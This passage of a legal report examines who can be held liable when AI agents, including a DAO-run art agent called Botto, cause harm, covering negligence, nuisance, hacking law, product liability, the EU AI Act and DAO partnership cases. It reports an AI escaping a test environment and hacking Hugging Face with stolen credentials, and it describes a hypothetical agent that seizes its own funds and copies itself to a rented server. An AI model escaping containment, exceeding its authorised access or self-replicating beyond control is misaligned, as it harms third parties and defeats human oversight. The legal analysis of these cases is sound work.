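A court could give Clara an enforceable remedy, but she cannot sue Botto's software. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no legal duties and cannot own property. Even when an agent controls a wallet, the law treats the money as belonging to someone else, or to nobody. Clara has to name a person or an organisation and explain why they are responsible for the false accusation.

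*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes changing this by making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. It contrasts this with a "fictive" approach, under which an AI breaks the law if a human doing the same thing would break it. Under either approach, Clara would still need somebody who could pay her.

### Agency and vicarious liability

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every precaution. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. A claimant must prove that the worker committed a legal wrong, that the defendant employed or similarly controlled the worker, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job.

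Software fails this test at the first step because it cannot agree to work for anyone. It also has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a legal wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The user may be liable for using the program badly, but not vicariously liable for what it did.

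The difference matters most when an owner has been careful. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue AI agent need not be malicious and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised. If a human employee did that, the employer would often have to pay, because the employee was still trying to serve the employer, but a careful owner of software may owe nothing. A court could close this gap with the fictive approach. It would ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong and, if so, hold the principal liable. But the court would have to decide how careful software should be, and it would still need a principal to hold liable.

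This connection is especially hard to make for DAOs because they split control. Klingemann works on Botto's code, a vendor or hosting company runs the machines, three of six key holders can spend the money, and voters choose the images. None of them directs Botto as a manager directs an employee.

Agency law is easier to apply to the people involved than to the AI agent. If Klingemann carelessly removed a safety filter, an organisation that directed his work might be liable for his mistake. It would be harder to hold anyone vicariously liable for ElevenYellow's mistakes, because BIP-43a describes the company as a vendor and people are not usually liable for the wrongs of independent contractors. In both cases, a court would first have to find a principal that exists in law.

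The law is simpler for contracts. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews it, and the software's actions count as those of the person using it. Disputes are still likely over agents that exceed their instructions. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on online platforms, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not settle when such an agent can legally bind its user.

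### Negligence

A negligence claim concerns what a person did or failed to do, so the court need not decide whether software can be an agent. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its chatbot misled a customer about refunds for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages.

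Botto's website has no such obvious owner. Each group would face a different version of the claim:

- **Coders** may have released an agent without testing for a foreseeable danger, or removed a safeguard. This is usually the strongest claim, because they can describe the risk and reduce it.
- **Hosts** rarely have a duty to inspect what customers run. A host that manages the agent closely, or ignores a specific warning, is more exposed than one that only rents out computers.
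- **Front-end operators** run the website or app through which the agent reaches the public. They may have published its output without checks or kept offering it after complaints.
- **Multisig signers** are hard to sue if they only hold keys. The claim is better if they knowingly paid for something dangerous, or had agreed to stop payments in an emergency and didn't.
- **Voters** might share the blame for approving a dangerous change. But a claimant would have to show that an individual voter owed a duty to strangers and that the vote contributed to the harm. Somebody who never voted has done nothing that could count as careless, though they may still owe money if a court treats the DAO as a partnership.

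Clara's complaint is about defamation, and in the United States an official such as a mayor must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If nobody read Botto's description before it was published, nobody knew it was false, but Clara could argue that publishing it unread was reckless because the team knew that language models invent facts. If the team published the text again after she complained, it could no longer claim that it didn't know what the text said.

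An American case suggests that Clara would struggle to win a defamation claim. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge found neither negligence nor reckless disregard, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Clara's case would be stronger in one respect, because Botto would have published the accusation publicly as the description of a work for sale.

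She would also find it hard to sue SuperRare in the United States, where websites are generally immune from liability for content others provide. In the EU, a hosting service can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and does not act promptly. Clara therefore has good reason to send a well-documented complaint even before she knows who runs the agent.

### Public nuisance and deception: California's case against OpenAI

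According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. California is now testing that question against OpenAI.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that it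 has strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI is a *public nuisance*, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as safety. The state has to prove that OpenAI created or helped create the nuisance, but not that anyone there ordered the break-in. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office describes the wrong as knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim is therefore about the company's own conduct, so the court need not decide whether an AI agent's act legally counts as its owner's.

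Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. To prove that, the state needs to compare what the company told the public with what it knew.

OpenAI's reply may help the company argue that its practices were reasonable. But it could also help California, because if every major lab has identified a danger, OpenAI could foresee it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

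California could bring similar claims over a DAO's agent. The natural defendants for nuisance would be the coders who released a dangerous system and the people who kept it running. Signers and voters would be more likely to be liable if they had knowingly funded or approved the dangerous part. A deception claim would target whoever made the misleading statement, so it might succeed without establishing who controlled the agent. For example, someone who advertised a human-operated agent as autonomous could be liable for the advertisement.

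The practical difference is that California knew whom to sue, as Lopez argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), which attributes the break-in to about 700 agents that all belonged to OpenAI. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for new rules for AI agents, but the point does not depend on accepting those rules. California had a known party to deal with at every stage of the case. Around the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that Bonta had served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If California wins, OpenAI can change how it tests its models and has the money to pay.

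When a company is known, a state can also identify and sue the people who run it. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit names five OpenAI companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Altman personally liable for conduct it calls reckless and wilful. A similar claim against a DAO's founder would need evidence of what the founder personally did, because a title such as Guardian proves little by itself.

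Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also warned that human operators, not their tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI, according to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

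In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts the warning with Ferguson's position two years earlier. The FTC had acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and Ferguson objected to penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible if the FTC distinguishes between a company's own agent and a tool that other people misuse. On that reading, people who operate a DAO's agent face a greater risk of FTC action than a programmer who only published its code. Clara could complain to the FTC, but private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

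### Hacking laws and the AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, requires intentional or knowing conduct. Alston & Bird observe that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable when the intruder is an autonomous agent. OpenAI's agents broke in without direct human instruction, so prosecutors might find no person with the required intent.

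Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought civil cases might be brought under the FTC's powers or state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that people suing them would not have to prove intent or carelessness.

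The next day Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. In the news release carried by Targeted News Service, they say the bill would hold both operators and developers liable for hacking incidents. It would create both criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

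Accounts of the bill differ on what a claimant would have to prove against a developer. Before the bill's release, Hawley described a rule against reckless design, Roll Call reported. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a lower standard. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

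The lower bar would make a large difference. Many capable language models can now find and exploit software flaws, so developers could rarely deny knowing about the risk, and cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. Under a recklessness rule, a developer who tried to prevent hacking but did it badly might escape liability.

If a DAO's agent broke into a company's systems, the obvious "developer" would be the coder and the obvious "operator" would be whoever ran the agent. A host or signer might count as an operator if they actively ran it. Voters who approved its use could reasonably argue that they did not operate it. The bill would not help Clara, because it covers only hacking.

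Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles that outsiders face when they take an AI developer to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people like Clara, who have no contract with the developer.

### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker or seller of a defective product. For some defects, they must prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. American courts developed these rules for physical goods and have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but the case settled before trial.

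The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Claimants would still have to prove fault in some cases. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes a provision that would make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care, which is close to ordinary negligence.

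The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive's preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, even when it results from an AI system's continuous learning. A large enough change to Botto, which started in 2021, could therefore bring it under the new rules.

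Suppose BottoDAO released an app for collectors, and a fault in it erased the family photographs on a buyer's laptop. The buyer would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim was plausible, a court could order the defendant to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the defendant refused. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and the buyer showed that the defect or link was likely.

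The main defendant would be the *manufacturer*, which includes anyone who develops a product, has it made, or markets it under their own name. This could cover the app's developers or an organisation behind the Botto brand. A signer who paid the bills would probably not count as a manufacturer. Voters who commissioned the app might count because they had it made, but a court might see the commission as the DAO's act rather than theirs.

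The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist gave away such a component and a business built it into a paid app, the business would be liable for the component's defects and the hobbyist would not. BottoDAO sells art and pays its contributors, so it would struggle to present such an app as non-commercial.

Product liability would not compensate Clara for damage to her reputation. The directive gives people a right to compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Its preamble excludes the content of digital files from the definition of a product, so a false sentence in an artwork's description would not normally make the artwork defective.

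### Duties on providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Regulators must prove that the defendant fits the role and broke one of its duties, but not that anyone was harmed.

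The definitions of provider and deployer both include any "other body" as well as people and legal entities, so one could argue that an unregistered DAO qualifies. A coder who released an agent under their own name could be a provider. People who run the agent professionally, through a website or server they manage, could be deployers. A company that only rents out servers would probably be neither. Casting a vote or signing a payment does not obviously count as using the system.

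Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act unless they are high-risk, involve practices it bans, or are subject to transparency duties. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are also excused from some paperwork unless their models pose a systemic risk. Supplying a system in the course of business counts as commercial under the Act, even if the system is free. Botto cannot currently use the exemption because its team has not published the code of its art engine.

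Of the Act's rules, those on transparency matter most to an AI artist. Providers must mark synthetic images in a way that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose *deepfakes*, meaning realistic AI-generated or altered content that people could mistake for a genuine record. For evidently artistic works, they can do so without spoiling the display. If Clara's portrait looked like a photograph, Botto would have to disclose that an AI had made it. This would be easy to do, and it would not prevent Botto from accusing her of taking bribes.

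Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. Clara could complain to a regulator, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claimants must prove fault and causation under each country's own rules. The directive would have been of limited use against an anonymous DAO, because claimants would still have needed to identify a defendant and show that the defendant was at fault.

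### When nobody knows whose agent it is

Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that moves its funds to a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has documented such a system. The Spore.fun agents that Hu and Rong describe come close, though people deliberately launched them. Whoever released Lucy without reasonable safeguards could still be liable for that decision after losing control of the agent, even though Lopez's article treats Lucy as ownerless. The victim would have to find that person, which could be difficult.

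A claimant can often sue before learning the defendant's name. American courts commonly allow suits against "John Doe" defendants, and the claimant can ask for subpoenas to hosting companies or crypto exchanges that have identified their customers. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022), the English High Court let a claimant serve legal papers by sending an NFT to two wallets. But a judgment against an unknown person has little value unless someone identifies them or an exchange holds assets that a court can reach.

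If the search fails, vicarious liability goes first, because it cannot work without a principal. Hacking claims that depend on a person's intent are nearly as weak. Claims about a third party's own conduct last longer:

| Route | Who may still be within reach | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A host or front-end operator | It owed a duty, knew of the danger and failed to take a reasonable step |
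| EU product liability | An EU distributor | The product was defective, and the distributor did not name its supplier or a liable EU business within a month of a request |
| Deception | A promoter | The promoter made a misleading claim that mattered to consumers |
| Public nuisance | Someone who knowingly helps to keep the agent running | They contributed to a substantial and unreasonable public danger |
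| EU AI Act | A professional deployer | They used the agent under their own authority and broke a specific duty |

The EU's rule on distributors is the only one of these designed for a missing manufacturer. It gives a shop or app store a strong reason to record who supplied its products. The rule also applies to some online marketplaces if they present a product as if they were supplying it themselves. But it helps only if there is a distributor and the directive covers that kind of harm. An agent that publishes directly to a blockchain may have no distributor.

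Intermediaries also have good defences. A host that rents out thousands of servers cannot examine every program, and one that runs sealed hardware may be unable to look inside. But once a host receives credible evidence of harm, it can usually switch off its own machine. So Clara should write to the host, the front-end operator and the marketplace at once, identify the false statement, and ask each of them to preserve its records and remove the work.

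## When DAO members can be made to pay

Clara's letters might persuade somebody to remove the accusation, but they won't get her compensation. Even if she proves that a programmer was careless, the programmer may be unable to pay, so she will want to know whether she can collect from the rest of the DAO. A DAO that has set up a company or another legal entity can usually owe debts in its own name. If a DAO's members never set one up, a court may decide that they formed a partnership or an association without meaning to.

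### Partnerships and associations

Under California law, which judges have applied in the main American cases, two or more people form a *general partnership* if they carry on a business for profit as co-owners. They need not register, sign anything or even intend to form a partnership. The partnership is liable for wrongs that a partner commits in the ordinary course of its business. It can therefore be the principal that Clara's claim would otherwise lack.

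Partners are *jointly and severally liable* for the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose a court orders a DAO and its four partners to pay Clara $300,000, and the treasury holds $100,000. She normally has to try the treasury first, and can then demand the remaining $200,000 from whichever partner is easiest to find. If the partners share losses equally, the one who paid can claim $50,000 from each of the others. But if two of the others are known only by their wallet addresses, that partner may recover only $50,000 and lose $150,000.

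An *unincorporated association* is a broader category. In California it covers any group that people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. Claimants can sue the group in its own name. Members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, though they remain liable for their own wrongs. Members of an association that does business for profit lack this protection and may well be partners. A DAO that sells art and shares the proceeds, as Botto's does, would struggle to qualify as a nonprofit.

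In either case, a judgment against the group does not by itself let a claimant take a member's savings. The claimant generally needs a judgment against that member as well.

### The Ooki judgment

Ooki DAO started as bZeroX LLC, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. The company ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, and it held keys that could change the code, pause trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the holders of its token, who formed bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

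In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and sued the DAO. The DAO had no address where court papers could be delivered, so the agency used the help chat on Ooki's website and posted a notice on its forum. After crypto groups objected, Judge William Orrick had the agency also serve Bean and Kistner as token holders. In December he ruled that the DAO had received proper notice. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that this ruling rested on the finding that the CFTC had adequately alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association.

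Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale, offered the explanation that anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

Judge Orrick of the Northern District of California gave a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), so he assumed that the CFTC's factual allegations were true. He held that the DAO was an association, and so a "person" that could break the law on commodities trading. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations) and ordered the DAO's website to be shut down. According to the CFTC (2023), the order included permanent trading bans and extended to companies that provided the DAO with web hosting or domain names. The part covering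 those companies could take effect even if no member paid the penalty.

This final judgment was against the DAO alone and did not order any token holder to pay. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the holders who had voted their tokens. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, objecting that the definition would discourage people from taking part in governance.

The founders paid a settlement, which CoinMarketCap puts at $250,000. Orrick wrote in the judgment that they had admitted running the platform unlawfully, but the CFTC order shows that they settled without admitting or denying the findings.

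### The bZx theft

In 2021 an attacker had already stolen about $55 million in cryptocurrency from the same DAO by phishing one of its developers. The DAO voted for a repayment plan, but the users who later sued said it would take thousands of years to repay them in full. They put their own losses at $1.7 million, according to Skadden's *Court Ruling Could Affect the Future Direction of DAOs* (2023).

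In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, these users sued Bean, Kistner, their company, two investment firms and the DAO under both of its names. They alleged that everyone who held the governance token was a partner. They argued that the partners had a duty to keep the funds safe, which included making sure that a phishing attack on one developer could not lead to a multimillion-dollar theft (quoted in Goodwin 2023). An AI agent that depends on one programmer has a similar weakness.

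On 27 March 2023 Judge Larry Burns let the case continue. He found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that its token holders owed users a duty of care. Frankel (2023) observed in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* that, by this reasoning, anyone eligible to vote in 2021 faced liability.

But Burns only refused to dismiss the claim. He did not find any holder negligent or order anyone to pay. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* makes the same caveat and notes that his court was apparently the first to examine in substance what a DAO is under state law. It is unclear how the case ended.

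Erich Dylus, a lawyer who advises DAOs, expected a court to treat some DAOs as partnerships, but called it "super, super troubling" that holding a token might be enough to make someone a partner. He pointed out in The Defiant's *Governance Tokens Might Come With Legal Liability, US Judge Says* that anyone can send tokens to a wallet without its owner's consent. This is a strong objection because partners must at least be doing business together, even if they never intended to form a partnership, and someone who doesn't know they own a token isn't doing business with the other holders.

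### The Lido investors

The next major case produced a narrower theory. Lido DAO pools people's Ether and locks it up as collateral for validating transactions on Ethereum. It passes on most of the rewards and keeps 5%. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's governance tokens (LDO) in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. In December he sued, arguing that LDO was a security that the DAO should have registered. He wants to represent everyone who obtained LDO from 16 December 2022 onwards, so the claim could become very expensive.

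Lido's three founders seemed impossible to sue. One lived in Cyprus, another on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and nobody knew where the third was. Samuels instead sued the DAO and four investment firms that he said were partners in it. The DAO received notice through a post on its own forum, titled *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*.

A company called Dolphin CL argued that Lido was merely software, which nobody could sue. Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Samuels had alleged that token holders voted on decisions and that the DAO kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. He was suing the people who ran Lido, even though anyone might be able to run a copy of its software.

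The investors raised better objections. They argued that partners normally have to consent before a new partner joins, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria replied that partners can agree to waive that rule, and that Lido's founders had presumably done so when they designed a DAO with tradable votes. The investors also argued that Lido had no agreement to share profits. Chhabria replied that under California law, profit-sharing is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement. Lido had never distributed its income to token holders, although it could have.

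Samuels did not claim that every holder was a partner. His theory covered those with the capacity to "meaningfully participate" in running the business, and Chhabria applied it to each firm:

- **Paradigm** had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the original supply. It had reportedly guided Lido's development and written some of its code. It stayed in the case.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. It also stayed.
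- **Dragonfly** had spent $25 million and then voted for the DAO to sell it more tokens. Chhabria thought this was a closer call, but kept it in.
- **Robot Ventures** had joined in a purchase of 30 million LDO, and the DAO had called it a strategic partner. Samuels had not alleged that it did anything in governance, so Chhabria let it out. Samuels could try to bring it back if he found evidence of an active role.

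As in the bZx case, the court only refused to dismiss the claims against the remaining defendants. Chhabria expressly left open whether the evidence would show a partnership of the founders alone or one that included every holder.

He also noted that California may protect people from liability for what a partnership did before they joined. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that people who buy tokens later could take on "potentially limitless exposure" for old liabilities. The California protection would partly address that worry. New partners can still lose what they put in, and they are fully exposed to liability for anything that goes wrong after they join. If the DAO's AI agent publishes every week, that could happen soon.

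### What courts decided in 2025

The investors next tried to move these disputes out of court. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the district court refused to send the Lido case to arbitration because the defendants had waited too long to ask.

The following month an appeals court reached a similar result over Compound, the lending project whose upgrade once gave away tokens by mistake. Buyers of Compound's token had sued its DAO and several investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, for selling unregistered securities. In *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Andreessen Horowitz had given up any right to arbitration by litigating for twenty months. The court added that the firm had no such right anyway, because it was relying on terms that a buyer had accepted on the exchange Coinbase, and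 those terms covered only disputes between Coinbase and its customers.

After these two rulings, a wealthy DAO member cannot count on an exchange's terms to stop token buyers from suing in court. Neither ruling determines who is a partner, though, and the Ninth Circuit's decision does not set a precedent.

A New York decision was more favourable to developers. In February 2025 the Second Circuit held in *Risley v. Universal Navigation* that the operator of a decentralised exchange was not plausibly the seller of tokens that other people traded there. Donoho explains that the ruling depended on whether the operator stood between buyers and sellers or had only written code that carried out their trades. The ruling concerned who counts as a seller under securities law, so it offers little protection against a claim that someone ran a business as a partner.

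### England and Wales

English law could classify DAOs differently. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024) places them on a spectrum from "pure DAOs", whose members have avoided any legal form, to "digital legal entities", such as a company that uses smart contracts to run itself. "Hybrid arrangements" combine a legal entity with a part that has no legal form.

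A court may have to decide after the event what legal form a pure DAO had. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considers three possibilities: a general partnership, an unincorporated association, or a network of contracts in which some participants may act as agents for others. It does not choose between them because the classification depends on the facts of each DAO.

The Law Commission warns that English law defines an association differently from American law. English courts generally reserve the term for groups without a business purpose, such as sports clubs. An English association also has no legal existence apart from its members, so a claimant usually has to sue particular people instead of the group. An English court would therefore find it harder to reach a judgment like the one in Ooki.

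A DAO like Botto's, which sells art and shares the income, looks more like an English partnership, because a partnership exists when people carry on a business in common with a view to profit. If it were one, all the partners would be liable for its debts. The Law Commission asks whether founders, large holders or people who can change the code might be "more liable" than passive participants, but leaves this open as well.

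It may also be unclear which country's law applies, since a DAO's members can live anywhere. In the Lido case, the federal court applied the law of the state where it sat to decide whether the DAO could be sued, and nobody argued for another country's law. A claimant who can choose where to sue may therefore influence how a court classifies the DAO.

### Four people around an agent

Suppose Clara wins in California against a DAO with no legal entity that runs an agent much like Botto. The risk to a member's own money depends on which theory the court accepts:

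| Person | bZx: anyone eligible to vote with tokens | CFTC: token holders who have voted | Lido: people who can meaningfully take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive holder | Exposed | Not exposed | Probably not exposed |
| Weekly art voter | Exposed if they hold tokens | Unclear | Exposed mainly if they hold a lot |
| Proposal author | Exposed if they hold tokens | Exposed if they have voted | Exposed if they have real influence |
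| Multisig signer | Exposed if they hold tokens | Exposed if they have voted | Exposed if they help to run the DAO |

The **passive holder** has the best defence, because only the bZx theory clearly covers them. Botto's rules might weaken even a claim under that theory, since holders cannot vote until they stake their tokens. The defence may be weaker for a very large holder. Robot Ventures escaped the claim against it after buying an unknown quantity of tokens, but a court might think that someone with a tenth of the supply could take part, whether or not they do.

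The **weekly art voter** could be held liable as a partner because they help decide what the business sells and receive a share of the proceeds. California law presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's *profits* is a partner, unless the share is payment for their work. It does not treat a share of *gross returns*, meaning income before expenses, as proof of partnership. Botto's voters share 40% of the auction proceeds, which looks more like gross returns. They could also argue that the money pays them for training the software.

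These arguments should protect most small voters under the Lido theory. Somebody who votes only with free points holds no tokens, so the bZx theory would not cover them either. A holder who regularly decides the winner and also votes on the DAO's rules is more exposed. Dragonfly remained a defendant in the Lido case partly because it had voted on a sale to itself. A large Botto holder who votes to give large holders more Voting Points is doing something similar.

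The **proposal author** takes part in governance openly and leaves a written record. Someone who once suggested a spelling correction faces little risk of liability, but a core team member who regularly writes the DAO's budgets and rules looks like someone running a business. Clara could also sue them for their own carelessness, without proving that a partnership existed.

The **multisig signer** is the most exposed of the four if they also hold tokens and help to run the DAO. The team members who hold Botto's treasury keys may well do both. Such signers control the money Clara wants to collect, a court can order them to act, and their signatures show what they did. A signer who owns no tokens and only carries out votes for a fixed fee has a much stronger defence, because they look like a contractor rather than a co-owner.

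A member's ability to pay may matter as much as any of this. Samuels sued four investment firms rather than trying to find thousands of small holders. The users in the bZx case also named investors alongside the founders. Clara would probably pursue a well-known collector with a million staked tokens rather than an unpaid moderator, even if the moderator knew more about the agent.

Clara has an advantage over many crypto claimants because she owns no tokens. The Lido defendants argued that Samuels had become a partner by buying LDO and was therefore equally to blame. Chhabria rejected this because nothing suggested that Samuels had helped to run the business. The argument would be harder to reject under the bZx theory, which makes every eligible holder a partner. A collector who bought a defective work from Botto and also voted on its rules might be suing a partnership they belonged to.

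Courts have not tested any of this for AI agents. The Ooki, bZx and Lido cases concerned financial software, and the claims were about what people had failed to register or secure. Clara would also have to show that somebody in the DAO was legally responsible for what the agent did. The suit over ai16z named its DAO as a defendant, but the parties settled before a court could rule on who belonged to the DAO.

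The Lido ruling suggests how a court might respond if a DAO blamed its AI. Dolphin's argument that Lido was only autonomous software failed at that stage because Samuels had described people who voted, spent money and hired staff. Members of Botto's DAO do much the same. Dolphin's argument would be more plausible for Spore.fun's agents, whose token buyers have no known way to overrule them. Holders of Truth Terminal's memecoin would also be hard to hold liable as co-owners running a business, because the token gives them no voting rights and therefore little control.

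### Does a DAO shield its developers?

Regulators and judges suspect that some people set up DAOs to avoid responsibility. The CFTC called the Ooki judgment a "wake-up call" for anyone who hoped to get round the law by adopting a DAO, in a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person and Orders the Shutdown* (2023). Chhabria wrote that DAOs seem designed, at least in part, to avoid legal liability. Higgins and Bacina (2023) report that Burns repeatedly cited the bZx founders' statements about moving from a company to a DAO.

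Under partnership law, a developer who releases a risky agent and then hands control to a DAO may make hundreds of token holders possible defendants as well. Those holders did not design the agent, and most could not repair it. If the developer is anonymous or lives abroad, the holders who can be found may also have to pay the developer's share.

However, the handover does not release the founders from liability. The CFTC's order held Bean and Kistner responsible for violations both before and after the DAO took over. They were also defendants in the bZx case. Even the narrowest partnership that Chhabria considered would have consisted of Lido's founders, and investors who had to pay could have sought a contribution from those founders. Founders are also liable for their own carelessness, whatever the DAO's legal status.

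The charge is therefore mostly wrong about the law but partly right about practice. Lido's founders were not defendants because Samuels apparently could not bring them before an American court, and the same could happen with a company whose founders live abroad. But a DAO adds a large group of people who may be liable in the founders' place without having realised it.

The cases also give members a reason to take less part in governance. Robot Ventures was dismissed from the suit because Samuels could not point to anything it had done in governance, and the people behind Ooki may have stayed away from court to avoid identifying themselves. An AI agent is safer when informed people question proposals and vote against bad ones. If holders respond to these rulings by no longer participating, control will pass to the few who are willing to risk liability or are confident that nobody can find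 them.

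## What changes when the DAO takes a legal form

A DAO can reduce the risk to its members by setting up a *legal wrapper*, an entity such as a company, foundation or association that acts for the DAO. The entity can sign contracts, own property and owe debts in its own name. Its members have *limited liability*, which means they can lose what they put in but do not have to pay the entity's debts from their own savings, though they remain liable for their own wrongs.

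### The main choices

Wyoming offers DAOs two legal forms. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, passed in 2021, created one of them, the **DAO LLC**, by letting a limited liability company (LLC) declare itself a DAO in its founding documents. A DAO LLC needs only one member and may share its profits. It must have a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers, and it must identify the smart contracts that run it. The 2021 version of the law also requires the company to amend its founding documents whenever those contracts change, and dissolves a company that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. If the founding documents and a smart contract conflict, the smart contract usually prevails, so a bug could override what the members thought they had agreed.

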